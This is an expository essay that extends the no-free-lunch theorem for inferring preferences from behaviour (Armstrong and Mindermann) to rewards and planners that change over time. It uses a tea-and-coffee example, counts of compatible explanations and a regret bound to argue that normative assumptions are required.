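# Extending the no-free-lunch theorem for value learning to rewards that change over time

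## The original theorem about fixed rewards

The no-free-lunch theorem for value learning states that an agent's preferences cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by showing that any preferences fit whatever a person does, given a suitable account of how that person turns preferences into actions. They also showed that favouring simple explanations, the usual remedy when too many explanations fit, does not solve the problem. They assumed an agent whose preferences and planning habits never change. Real people's do change, but any account of what an observer could learn about them has to start from the fixed case, because it supplies the definitions.

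The theorem is about inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, which is a numerical score, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Economists have long studied the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of fitted a reward for route choice to 110 million trips from Google Maps. A reward that predicts behaviour well may be enough for that use. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish such imitation from trying to find out what a person really wants, which takes more than a reward that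 predicts well. The theorem applies to this second purpose, so it matters for AI systems that are supposed to serve human preferences and have to infer them first.

Most methods in the field assume that people choose optimally, or optimally with some random noise. But people also err systematically, and an observer who does not know in advance how a person errs must infer both the person's preferences and their errors.

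### Tea, coffee and the basic terms

Suppose Nora drinks either tea or coffee each morning, after sleeping either well or badly. How she slept is the *state*, and the drink is the *action*. Her *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives an action for each state. Nora's policy is to drink tea after sleeping well and coffee after sleeping badly.

A *reward function* R represents what Nora wants by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. On a good morning, it might give tea 0.6 and coffee 0.2. The *planner* p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of Nora's rationality and bias, including her foresight, her forgetfulness and her habit of reaching for whatever is nearest. A planner and a reward function form a *decomposition* of the observed policy π, or a compatible pair, if p(R) = π. The observer's task is to find the right decomposition.

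The observer also knows the environment, meaning the probability that each action leads from one state to another (drinking coffee may make a bad night more likely, for example). Policies here are deterministic and depend only on the current state. But the state can include a person's whole history, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that their results then cover behaviour that depends on the past.

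### Any reward fits any policy

Theorem 1 has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. And for every planner p and every policy π that p can output, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward R, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the *indifferent planner* and write it p_π. The second half is true by definition, since a planner can output π only if it returns π for some reward.

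Suppose the observer wonders whether Nora loves coffee and detests tea every morning, so that R gives coffee 1 and tea −1 in both states. Under the indifferent planner, this reward still yields what she does, which is to drink tea after good nights and coffee after bad ones. The proof only needs the planner's output at one reward, so it doesn't depend on a planner that ignores its reward altogether, which may seem like cheating. If we take any planner, however sensible, and change only its output at the coffee-lover's reward to Nora's actual habit, the new planner and that reward form a compatible pair.

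So compatibility puts no restriction at all on the reward and hardly any on the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see in this an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without some further premise. They also put it in terms of probability. To learn about R from π, an observer needs the likelihood of the policy given the reward, and that is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

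The term P(p) is a prior belief about how people plan. Without it, the likelihood cannot be computed, and watching Nora cannot change the observer's beliefs about her reward.

Theorem 1 is mathematically slight, and its authors call the proof trivial. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published, one referee thought that the no-free-lunch part largely repeated earlier work and that the novelty was in what the paper shows about simplicity.

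### Three explanations that contain no information about preferences

That argument runs through three *degenerate decompositions*, which anyone can build mechanically from the policy.

One pair, (p_π, 0), combines the indifferent planner with the zero reward, which gives 0 to everything. The planner returns π for any reward, including this one. On this account, Nora wants nothing and drinks what she does purely out of routine.

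Another puts everything into the reward. The *copied reward*, R_π, gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action:

| | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Slept well | 1 | 0 |
| Slept badly | 0 | 1 |

R_π is paired with the *greedy planner* p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in the current state. On a good morning, tea has reward 1 and coffee has reward 0, so the planner outputs tea. On a bad morning the rewards are swapped and it outputs coffee. Hence p_g(R_π) = π. Under this interpretation, Nora is perfectly rational and always does what she wants.

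The last is the double negative. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). The planner −p_g therefore picks the action with the lowest reward. Pairing it with −R_π, the copied reward with its signs reversed, cancels the signs, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π. Under this pair, Nora hates every drink she takes and always chooses the worse one.

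We can't learn from any of the three explanations where Nora goes wrong. Under the indifferent and greedy explanations, she never loses any reward by her choices, and under the double negative, she loses one unit at every step. A useful account of a person would count some choices as mistakes and not others.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the data, scientists and statisticians commonly prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann use the most general form of this preference, which measures simplicity by *description length*, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. The description length K of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. An observer with a simplicity prior gives more weight to pairs (p, R) with smaller K.

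Description length depends on the programming language. Anyone could design a language in which Nora's true planner and reward have the one-character program "0" while every rival needs a very long one. For any two languages the resulting lengths differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as one likes, so the argument needs some notion of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann get one from six elementary operations:

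- apply a planner to a reward, which gives a policy;
- turn a policy into its indifferent planner;
- turn a policy into its copied reward;
- attach the zero reward to a planner;
- attach the greedy planner to a reward;
- reverse the signs of both members of a pair.

Each operation takes a few lines of code in any ordinary language. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best so far. Combining these operations converts any compatible pair into each of the degenerate ones. For example, applying p to R gives π, and pairing π's indifferent planner with the zero reward gives (p_π, 0). Similar steps produce the other two, and sign reversal alone converts (p, R) into (−p, −R). A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these four conversions lengthens the description of a pair by more than c bits.

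Proposition 7 is that in a c-reasonable language all three degenerate pairs lie within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy. For the proof, let (p, R) be that simplest pair, whatever it is. The first chain converts it into (p_π, 0) at a cost of no more than c bits, so

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The same step works for the greedy pair and for the double negative. Every explanation of Nora's behaviour already contains her policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. The degenerate pairs add very little to that policy, so they can't be made much simpler. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, Armstrong observes that the complexity can be entirely in the planner or entirely in the reward without increasing the total.

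Proposition 8 applies to every compatible pair, including the true one. If (p, R) fits the policy, then so does (−p, −R), and their description lengths differ by at most c. Reversing the signs adds at most c bits to the description, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so the bound holds in both directions. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore has almost no basis for deciding whether Nora wants what she seems to want or the exact opposite.

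Even an opposite reward can be paired with a plausible planner. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only to four tens. She might call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably does not have the tens, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and has concluded from his confident manner that he does have them. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell which reward she has, but they would first have to establish what the symbols in it refer to, which is also a hard problem.

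The strength of the propositions depends on c. The NeurIPS referee objected that the constant in an earlier draft might be large, so that "among the simplest" would include an enormous number of pairs, and asked for an upper bound. The published version still gives none, and leaves it to intuition whether c is low enough. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so a gap of twenty bits is a factor of about a million. Proposition 7 therefore allows the true explanation to outweigh the degenerate ones by some margin, but that margin can't grow with the richness of the person's behaviour, because c is the same for everyone.

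Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. One option is to penalise running time as well as length, because the greedy planner with the copied reward has to run the policy again for every action it compares. But the indifferent planner with zero reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself, so the penalty does not exclude it. For the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a planner that can read the reward's source code, recognise a copied reward and run the policy just once. Penalising only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial member. Requiring the two to be similarly complex excludes the three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the copied reward in the rest. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal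 version, was more cautious. He considered the proof specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggestive for other ways of penalising complicated models in machine learning.

### What the paper conjectures but does not prove

Neither proposition rules out that the sensible explanation of Nora is also among the simplest. According to Conjecture 9, it is not, because a decomposition that agrees with human judgements about rationality has a description length well above the minimum. The arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative because, as the authors explain, a formal definition of a sensible decomposition would come close to solving the whole problem.

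Armstrong and Mindermann begin with how detailed human bias is. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition has to get such quantities right for each bias and each situation. This detail is not enough for the argument, because the policy already contains everything the person does, biases included. The argument also needs the claim that choosing a sensible decomposition takes information that the policy lacks. To support this claim, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about how to interpret behaviour. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also differ over which answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between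 gambles, is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If the verdict depends on who gives it and when, then specifying one verdict takes extra bits of information. They add that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences for a very long time without finding one, which they call indicative and not a proof.

If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours empty explanations. If it is false, as some critics think it may be, the degenerate pairs are still within c bits of the best, and Proposition 8 still applies to the true pair and its negative. Skalse and Abate later described the results as impossibility theorems for learning a reward and a model of behaviour together from a single stream of data. That description fits Propositions 7 and 8 whether or not the conjecture is true.

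### What an AI system risks by acting on an inferred reward

An AI system that has settled on some compatible pair might go on to maximise the reward in it. To measure what could go wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann use *regret*: the difference between what the best policy would have earned under the person's true reward and what the system's own policy earns. They take their bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied a machine that sees its reward only through a faulty signal. For any policy μ that the system follows,

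max_R Reg(μ, R) ≥ ½ · max_{μ′, R} Reg(μ′, R).

In words, every policy has a worst case at least half as bad as the worst that any policy could suffer.

The proof compares a reward R with its negative, −R. Let R be the reward with the largest gap between the values of the best and worst policies. Let b, w and v be the values under R of the best policy, the worst policy and μ. The regret of μ under R is b − v. Under −R all values change sign, so the best policy has value −w, μ has value −v, and the regret of μ is v − w. The two regrets add up to b − w, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half of that. By Theorem 1, both R and −R fit whatever the person did, so no observation can rule out the reward under which μ has this high regret.

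For example, a kitchen machine might have to serve Nora either tea or coffee tomorrow, where one drink is worth 1 to her and the other −1. Serving tea gives a regret of 0 if she wants tea and 2 if she wants coffee. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, which is half the maximum and the best guarantee possible. Watching Nora for months beforehand does not improve this guarantee unless the machine's designers have assumed something about how her choices relate to her wishes.

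This is a worst-case bound, not a forecast. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that Nora systematically drinks what she hates will expect a much smaller regret, and will probably be right, but that opinion does not come from her behaviour. Everitt and colleagues found their theorem unsurprising, because a signal that may be corrupt in any way has no connection with the true reward. They concluded that one should state precisely how the signal and the true reward are related, and they proved positive results for cases where only a limited number of states are corrupt.

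### Milder kinds of ambiguity

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew long before 2018 that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Those older ambiguities are less serious than the one in the theorem, and most of them can be resolved.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide ambiguity about rewards into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity mostly concerns units. Doubling all of Nora's rewards, or adding the same amount to each, leaves her best choices unchanged. A constant reward also belongs here, since it makes every policy optimal. *Experimental* ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get something from a square y on the way. Moving the walls shows which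 is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which reveals how it weighs the two.

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can set up any environment can determine an optimal agent's reward to any desired precision, apart from the choice of units. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent direct choices, then offers it each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

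Similar results hold for noisy agents. A *softmax planner* chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where β is a rationality parameter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards remain possible when the planner is known to be softmax. Some of the remaining ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which adds an amount to the reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the ranking of actions never changes. This ambiguity doesn't matter for finding the best policy in the same environment, but it can ruin predictions in a different one. Rawat and Rust report that observing a softmax agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines its reward up to a constant.

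They also give an example showing that a reward copied from behaviour is easy to construct even here. The reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If Nora has coffee after 80 per cent of her bad nights, coffee gets log 0.8 and tea gets log 0.2. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, and since they sum to 1 in every state, every state has the same future value. A softmax planner with β = 1 then reproduces her behaviour exactly, although this reward is in general not the true one. Because the observer knows how the agent plans, a second environment can show that the reward is wrong.

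When the planner is unknown, observing a person in several environments does not get around Theorem 1. If we observe Nora at home, at her sister's and in a hotel, we can treat the place as part of the state. Her habits in the three places then form one larger policy, and the theorem applies to it as before.

All the solutions above assume a known planner. This is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about which rewards or planners are plausible that cannot be derived from observed behaviour. Readers of Armstrong's informal version objected that such assumptions are easy to make. One of them had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to rule out the fully anti-rational explanation and several others. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd explanation is easy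 to exclude, but replied that very many wrong rewards remain after the obvious ones are gone, and that excluding them all amounts to specifying the right answer by hand. Neither side settled how many assumptions would be enough. Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to completely eliminate ambiguity or errors in the assumed planner, except possibly in very narrow domains.

### The observer knows the whole policy

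Throughout the paper, the observer knows π perfectly, which means knowing what Nora would do in every state, including any she never reaches. Armstrong and Mindermann assume this to separate their problem from an ordinary shortage of data. They note that such an observer can already predict everything she does and has nothing left to learn by watching. The assumption makes the negative result stronger, because even more explanations would fit if the observer knew less about the policy.

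In practice, people see less than the full policy. Amin and Singh distinguish between observing a policy and observing a trajectory, which is the sequence of states that occurred and the actions the agent took in them. The difference is fairly small as long as the policy is fixed. Nora sleeps badly often enough for an observer to see a morning after a bad night, and one such morning shows what she does after every bad night.

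That step from one morning to the rest relies on her policy staying the same. If her policy can change between Monday and Tuesday, Monday's cup reveals only one action in one state, and nobody will ever observe what she would have drunk that same Monday after the other kind of night. Formally, one can keep the fixed setting by writing the date into the state, just as the paper's example of an overridden human writes the override into the state. Theorem 1 then holds unchanged. The 2018 paper could give its observer the complete policy as a convenience, but a state that includes the date occurs only once, so no amount of observation can reveal that policy.

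## Deciding what may change and counting the explanations that fit

### Writing the date into the state

With the date in the state, the 2018 theorem already covers people who change. Suppose an observer watches Nora for T days, where T is the *horizon*, and let R_t be her reward and π_t her policy on day t. Replace every state s by a pair (s, t), so that "slept badly" becomes "slept badly on day 3". Whatever Nora does on day t now leads to a state dated t + 1, with the same probabilities as before. On these dated states, define a single reward and a single policy:

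R*((s, t), a) = R_t(s, a)  and  π*(s, t) = π_t(s).

R* is a single fixed table with a separate block of entries for each day, so ten different rewards over ten days become one reward on a state space ten times as large.

Theorem 1 therefore applies to R* and π* without changes. For every sequence of policies and every sequence of rewards, some planner maps the rewards to the policies. If Nora drinks tea for five days and coffee for the next five, her behavior is consistent with a constant love of tea, a constant love of coffee, or a taste that flips every morning. No published paper seems to state the extension in this general form, but it requires only the 2018 definitions.

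The degenerate decompositions also carry over. The copied reward now gives 1 each day to whatever Nora drank that day, and the greedy planner picks that drink. On this account, her planner stayed the same and her wants changed whenever her behaviour did. The indifferent planner becomes a *drifting planner*, which outputs π_t on day t whatever the reward is. Her wants may then have stayed the same while her habits changed. So an observer can always attribute a change in behaviour entirely to the reward or entirely to the planner.

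Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a related result about how an AI system should act for a person whose reward depends on a changing *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. To convert their problem into an ordinary one with a fixed reward, they include the history in the state and give no reward until the last step, when the reward is the value of the whole history. Somebody must first decide what a history is worth when the person's earlier and later rewards disagree about it, and Carroll and colleagues argue that enlarging the state does not make that decision. R* already has one such decision built in, because adding up its entries judges each day by the reward Nora has on that day. This is one of eight options that they compare. The regret bound depends on this choice because regret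 compares totals, but inference from behaviour does not, because Theorem 1 involves no totals.

### Four versions of the problem

A planner for the dated states takes Nora's whole sequence of rewards and returns her whole sequence of policies. Her drink on day 1 may depend on what she will want on day 10. People who ask whether someone's preferences have changed usually have something narrower in mind, and under narrower assumptions the observer might learn more. There are four natural versions:

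- *Both change.* Each day has its own reward and its own planner, with p_t(R_t) = π_t for every t.
- *Only the reward changes.* One planner p operates throughout, with p(R_t) = π_t for every t.
- *Only the planner changes.* Nora has one reward R throughout, with p_t(R) = π_t for every t.
- *The planner takes the whole sequence.* A single planner P turns all the rewards into all the policies at once, with P(R_1, …, R_T) = (π_1, …, π_T).

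Except in the whole-sequence version, the planner on day t uses only that day's reward. It can still account for an action's later consequences, but it evaluates them as if that day's reward would last. People often know that their rewards will change, and can plan for it.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the effect of such foresight with an agent that can buy a gym membership, then exercise, and then enjoy the benefit. The rewards for these steps are −1, −16 and 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats staying at home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. A *resolute* agent keeps to its first plan and exercises.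 A *naïve* agent does not expect its ranking to reverse, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the reversal and never buys.

The reward function is the same in all three cases, and the reversal comes from the discounting. But someone whose reward will change can be sophisticated too. If Nora knows that she will go off coffee next week, she may decide against buying a large bag today, and no planner that receives only today's reward can represent that reason. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use a known planner that has this foresight. They study softmax agents with a different reward at each step and compute the policy backwards from the last step, so what the agent does today depends on all its later rewards. They point out that ambiguity about the reward can arise at every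 step even when the planner is known.

The border between reward and planner is partly a matter of convention. Suppose Nora refuses a second coffee because she has just had one, or gives up coffee because she has read that it is bad for her heart. Carroll and colleagues find it debatable whether the first case, satiation, is a change of reward, and they think it strange to describe the second, a change of belief, that way. Their framework leaves the question open because existing methods of learning rewards pick up moods, biases and passing wants along with preferences and cannot separate them. An observer who assumes that only the reward or only the planner changes has already decided how to classify such cases.

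### Bad shopping or changed tastes

Deciding what may change affects how economists read real data. They can test whether a shopper's purchases fit any stable preference by looking for contradictions. Suppose that on Monday a cup of tea costs 2 and a cup of coffee costs 1, and Nora buys two teas. She could have had two coffees for half the money, so she apparently prefers the teas. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she pays 4 for two coffees when two teas would have cost 2. No stable preference explains both purchases, as long as she would rather have more than less. Either she shopped badly on at least one day, or her tastes changed overnight.

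Crawford and Pless (2026) set out these two readings in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* Drawing on earlier theoretical work, they note that the two are observationally equivalent, meaning that purchases fail the test under one reading exactly when they fail it under the other. They adopt the bad-shopping reading because an economist can calculate wasted money from prices and purchases, but would need to know the shopper's preferences to describe how those preferences changed.

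Their measure is the share of spending that a shopper uses efficiently. Nora's is 0.5, because on each day the other drinks would have cost half of what she paid. Crawford and Pless analysed the daily 2015 purchases of 1,664 Danish households, found an average of 0.51, and concluded that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budget. This figure is somewhat fragile, since shoppers buy few products on any one day and the economists had to fill in 98 per cent of the prices with random draws from prices seen on other days. It also depends on the assumption that tastes were stable, because the money was not wasted to the extent that households wanted different things on different days.

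As evidence for their reading, Crawford and Pless point out that households that reported more stress and anxiety scored better. They argue that an artefact of daily data would not vary with people's state of mind. This is a reasonable argument that the measure reflects something about the shoppers. It doesn't show that the measure captures the quality of their decisions, because worried people might just have steadier tastes.

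In inverse reinforcement learning, Shehab and colleagues let the reward vary and hold the planner fixed, while Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, hold the reward fixed and let the person learn to act better over time.

### Counting the explanations

With the continuous rewards of Armstrong and Mindermann, infinitely many explanations fit in each version. To get a finite count, we can assume that only N rewards are possible, for instance because each entry must lie on a grid. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are M = |A|^|S| policies. The counts then follow from the 2018 definitions by elementary steps.

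A planner assigns one of the M policies to each of the N rewards, so there are M^N planners. In the original problem, with one reward and one planner, the observer can choose any of the N rewards. The planner must output the observed policy π for that reward and can output anything for the other N − 1, which leaves M^(N−1) planners. So N · M^(N−1) planner-reward pairs fit π.

If both reward and planner may change, the observer can make this choice afresh every day, and the number of explanations is

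(N · M^(N−1))^T.

If only the planner changes, the observer chooses the reward once and a planner for each day:

N · M^((N−1)T).

For a planner that takes the whole sequence, we can reuse the original count, because the dated problem is the original problem with N^T rewards and M^T policies. Substituting these gives

N^T · M^(T(N^T − 1)).

Here T appears in an exponent inside an exponent, so the count is doubly exponential in the number of days.

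The version in which only the reward changes has no equally simple formula, because the same planner has to produce every day's policy. For a given planner p, the number of possible rewards on day t is the number of rewards that p sends to π_t. Multiplying over days and adding over planners gives

Σ_p Π_t (number of rewards R with p(R) = π_t).

Unlike the others, this sum depends on what the person did.

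In a simple example that ignores how Nora slept, there is only one state and her policy is the day's drink, so M = 2. Each drink has reward 0 or 1, so she can like neither, only tea, only coffee or both. This gives N = 4 and 2^4 = 16 planners. She drinks tea on five days out of ten and coffee on the other five, in any order.

If both reward and planner may change, (4 · 2^3)^10 = 2^50 explanations fit. If only the planner may change, 4 · 2^30 = 2^32 fit. With a whole-sequence planner, the number is 2^10,485,770, which has over three million digits. An eleventh day would raise the exponent to about 46 million.

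When only the reward changes, a planner that maps k of the four rewards to tea allows k possible rewards on each of the five tea days and 4 − k on each of the five coffee days, which makes k^5 · (4 − k)^5 reward histories. Four planners have k = 1 and contribute 243 histories each, six have k = 2 and contribute 1,024 each, and four have k = 3 and contribute 243 each. The two planners that output the same drink for every reward contribute none. The total is 972 + 6,144 + 972 = 8,088.

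| What may change | All explanations | Those that fit | Share that fits | Reward histories that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and planner | 2^60 | 2^50 | 1 in 1,024 | all 1,048,576 |
| Only the planner | 2^42 | 2^32 | 1 in 1,024 | all 4 |
| Only the reward | 2^24 | 8,088 | about 1 in 2,074 | 7,332 of 1,048,576 |
| Whole-sequence planner | 2^10,485,780 | 2^10,485,770 | 1 in 1,024 | all 1,048,576 |

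### Why the raw counts mislead

Most of the extra explanations in the whole-sequence version differ only in what the planner would have done with rewards that Nora never had, so their number alone doesn't show that this version is incomparably harder than the others. Many of them also make the absurd assumption that her first drink could depend on rewards she could not yet know about. If we allow each day's policy to depend only on rewards up to that day, the number of explanations that fit falls from 2^10,485,770 to 2^1,398,110, but their share of all explanations is still 1 in 1,024.

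The counts also depend on the grid of possible rewards. If each drink's reward can take any value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 441 possible rewards. When both the reward and the planner can change, the number of explanations that fit rises from 2^50 to about 2^4,488. Nora has drunk the same drinks, and the share of explanations that fit is still 1 in 1,024.

That share is M^(−T) in every version except the one with a fixed planner. The reason also explains why the observer learns nothing about the reward. Take any reward history, such as loving only tea for ten days. On each day the planner must output the drink Nora actually had when it receives that day's reward. Exactly half of all planners do so, and the same half-and-half split holds for every other reward. Ten days of drinks therefore eliminate 1,023 out of every 1,024 ways of planning under each reward history, and they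 never eliminate a reward history. In terms of probability, an observer who gives all planners equal weight has

P(π_1, …, π_T | R_1, …, R_T) = M^(−T)

for every sequence of rewards. Since the likelihood is the same for all of them, the observer's beliefs about the rewards stay exactly where they started, whatever they were. A thousand further days would not help.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the closest published parallel, which concerns learning in general. The proof covers all functions that assign one of k values to each of n inputs. After the learner has seen the values at m inputs, k^(n−m) functions still fit, and at each unseen input, equal numbers of them return each of the k values. In the paper's example, both inputs and values run from 0 to 18, and the function has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for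 11. About 288 quintillion functions still fit, and exactly one nineteenth of them return 0 for 0. A learner who started with equal belief in all functions therefore has no reason to guess 0 over any other value.

A planner is a function of this kind, with rewards as inputs and policies as outputs. Nora's observer has less information than the learner in the example, who knows which inputs produced the outputs, because the observer sees the drink and has to guess the reward.

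Ebtekar and colleagues extend their result to a series of functions that the learner meets one after another. Even if the learner has seen the earlier functions completely, equally many of the remaining hypotheses predict each possible next function. This matches the case of a changing planner. If all sequences of planners start with equal weight and the observer learns exactly how Nora planned on each of the first nine days, all 16 planners are still equally likely on the tenth.

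The obvious objection is that nobody should hold such a prior. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of an observer with a uniform prior over possible sequences of sky colours. After a thousand years of blue skies, this observer would think green just as likely as blue tomorrow. The uniform prior over planners is just as odd, because it gives a planner that makes a tea lover drink coffee the same weight as one that makes a tea lover drink tea.

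But rejecting the uniform prior does not settle what should replace it. David Wolpert, who proved well-known theorems of this type, replied to such objections that, for any two learning methods, as many priors favour one as the other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) criticises this reply and asks why one should postulate any prior over learning situations at all. The extended theorem does not depend on the uniform prior being right. The calculation shows only that counting explanations cannot replace a normative assumption. If the observer believes that people usually drink what they like, Nora's drinking tea is evidence that she likes it, but the observer did not get that belief from watching her.

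### What a fixed planner allows the observer to learn

When only the reward changes, the observer learns that Nora's reward differed between any two days on which her policy differed. This follows because a planner is a function and returns the same policy whenever it receives the same reward. This is the only restriction, so a reward history fits as long as no reward occurs on both a tea day and a coffee day. One can then define a planner that returns tea for every reward on the tea days and coffee for every reward on the coffee days. In the ten-day case, only 0.7 per cent of the reward histories meet this condition.

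The observer learns that Nora's reward changed, but not what it was on any day. If a reward history fits, then swapping "likes only tea" with "likes only coffee" throughout gives another history that fits, with a planner whose outputs for those two rewards are also swapped. The same holds for any other relabelling of the four rewards. Under a uniform prior, each reward therefore keeps a probability of one quarter on every day, however long the observer watches.

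Repeated behaviour provides weaker evidence in the opposite direction. Over two days, 16 planners and 16 pairs of rewards make 256 explanations, and in 64 of them the reward is the same on both days. The observer who weighs them equally starts with a probability of 0.25 that the reward did not change. If Nora drinks tea on both days, 80 explanations fit. The reward is unchanged in 32 of these, so the probability rises to 0.4.

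More tea days then weaken this conclusion. After ten of them, the probability that her reward was the same on the first two days falls to about 0.27. A long run of tea is also evidence for the planner that outputs tea whatever Nora wants, and the probability of that planner has risen from 0.06 to 0.81. If she plans that way, her drinks don't show what she wants, and her wants may have changed every morning. So even if her planner cannot change, an observer can mistake a fixed habit for a stable preference, or the reverse.

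These results assume that the planner doesn't change. Suppose instead that Nora keeps her planner overnight with probability q, and otherwise gets one at random from all sixteen. The probability that her reward stayed the same is (1 + q)/(4 + q) after two teas and (1 − q)/(4 − q) after a tea and a coffee.

| Probability q that the planner stayed | Reward unchanged, after tea and tea | Reward unchanged, after tea and coffee |
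|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A switch from tea to coffee proves that Nora's reward changed if q = 1, is moderate evidence of a change if q = 0.5, and is no evidence if q = 0. Armstrong and Mindermann's likelihood already required a prior over planners. Once planners can change, the observer needs a prior over sequences of planners, which must specify how strongly Monday's planner tends to resemble Tuesday's. Assuming a fixed planner is one extreme choice of this prior.

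### One life gives one action a day

So far we have assumed that the observer knows each day's complete policy. In the single-state example, the policy was just the day's drink, so the observer could see all of it. If we bring back Nora's sleep, each day's policy specifies one drink for after a good night and one for after a bad night, and the observer sees only one of these choices each morning.

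In general, one observed action fixes the policy in one state and leaves it open in the other |S| − 1. Over T days, the number of deterministic policy sequences that fit what happened is

|A|^((|S|−1)T).

For Nora's ten mornings, the count is 2^10 = 1,024. If the state distinguished fifty situations instead of two, the count would be 2^490. A randomised policy is even harder to identify, because seeing Nora drink coffee once rules out only policies under which she never drinks coffee in that state.

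This gap adds to the ambiguity between planner and reward. Unless the planner is fixed, every policy sequence has the same number of explanations, so the earlier counts only have to be multiplied by the new one. With two states there are four policies. An observer who knew all ten of Nora's daily policies could rule out all but about one in a million explanations, while someone who had seen only her ten drinks could rule out all but one in 1,024.

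The gap also weakens the one firm inference that was possible with a fixed planner. If Nora has tea on Monday after a good night and coffee on Tuesday after a bad one, the same policy can account for both. The observer can conclude that her policy changed only if she acts differently in the same state. Two mornings are in the same state only if the description includes everything her choice could depend on, such as the weather or whether there is any milk left. The more detail the observer adds to the description, the more rarely a state recurs. If the state contains her whole history, as the 2018 definitions allow, it never recurs, so no change in her behaviour can prove a change in her policy or anything else.

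The amount of data an observer needs to learn an agent's policy depends on whether that policy changes over time. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) begins with an agent whose policy is fixed and possibly random. If the agent keeps returning to every state, one long record is enough, because the proportion of visits on which it takes each action converges to the true probability. For a policy that varies over a finite number of steps, Cao and colleagues note that the observer needs many separate runs through the whole period. The observer learns nothing about rewards in states that no run can reach. An engineer can restart a robot and watch its day 3 a thousand times, but an observer can watch Nora's day 3 only once.

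One substitute is to observe many people. Carroll and colleagues sketch a procedure that groups them by cognitive state and learns one reward function for each group. It assumes that different people can share a cognitive state, that the observer can identify each person's state, and that these states develop the same way in everyone. If these assumptions hold, the other members of a group can show what Nora would have done on a given day if she had slept differently. This supplies the missing parts of her policy, but dividing that policy into a planner and a reward still requires a normative assumption.

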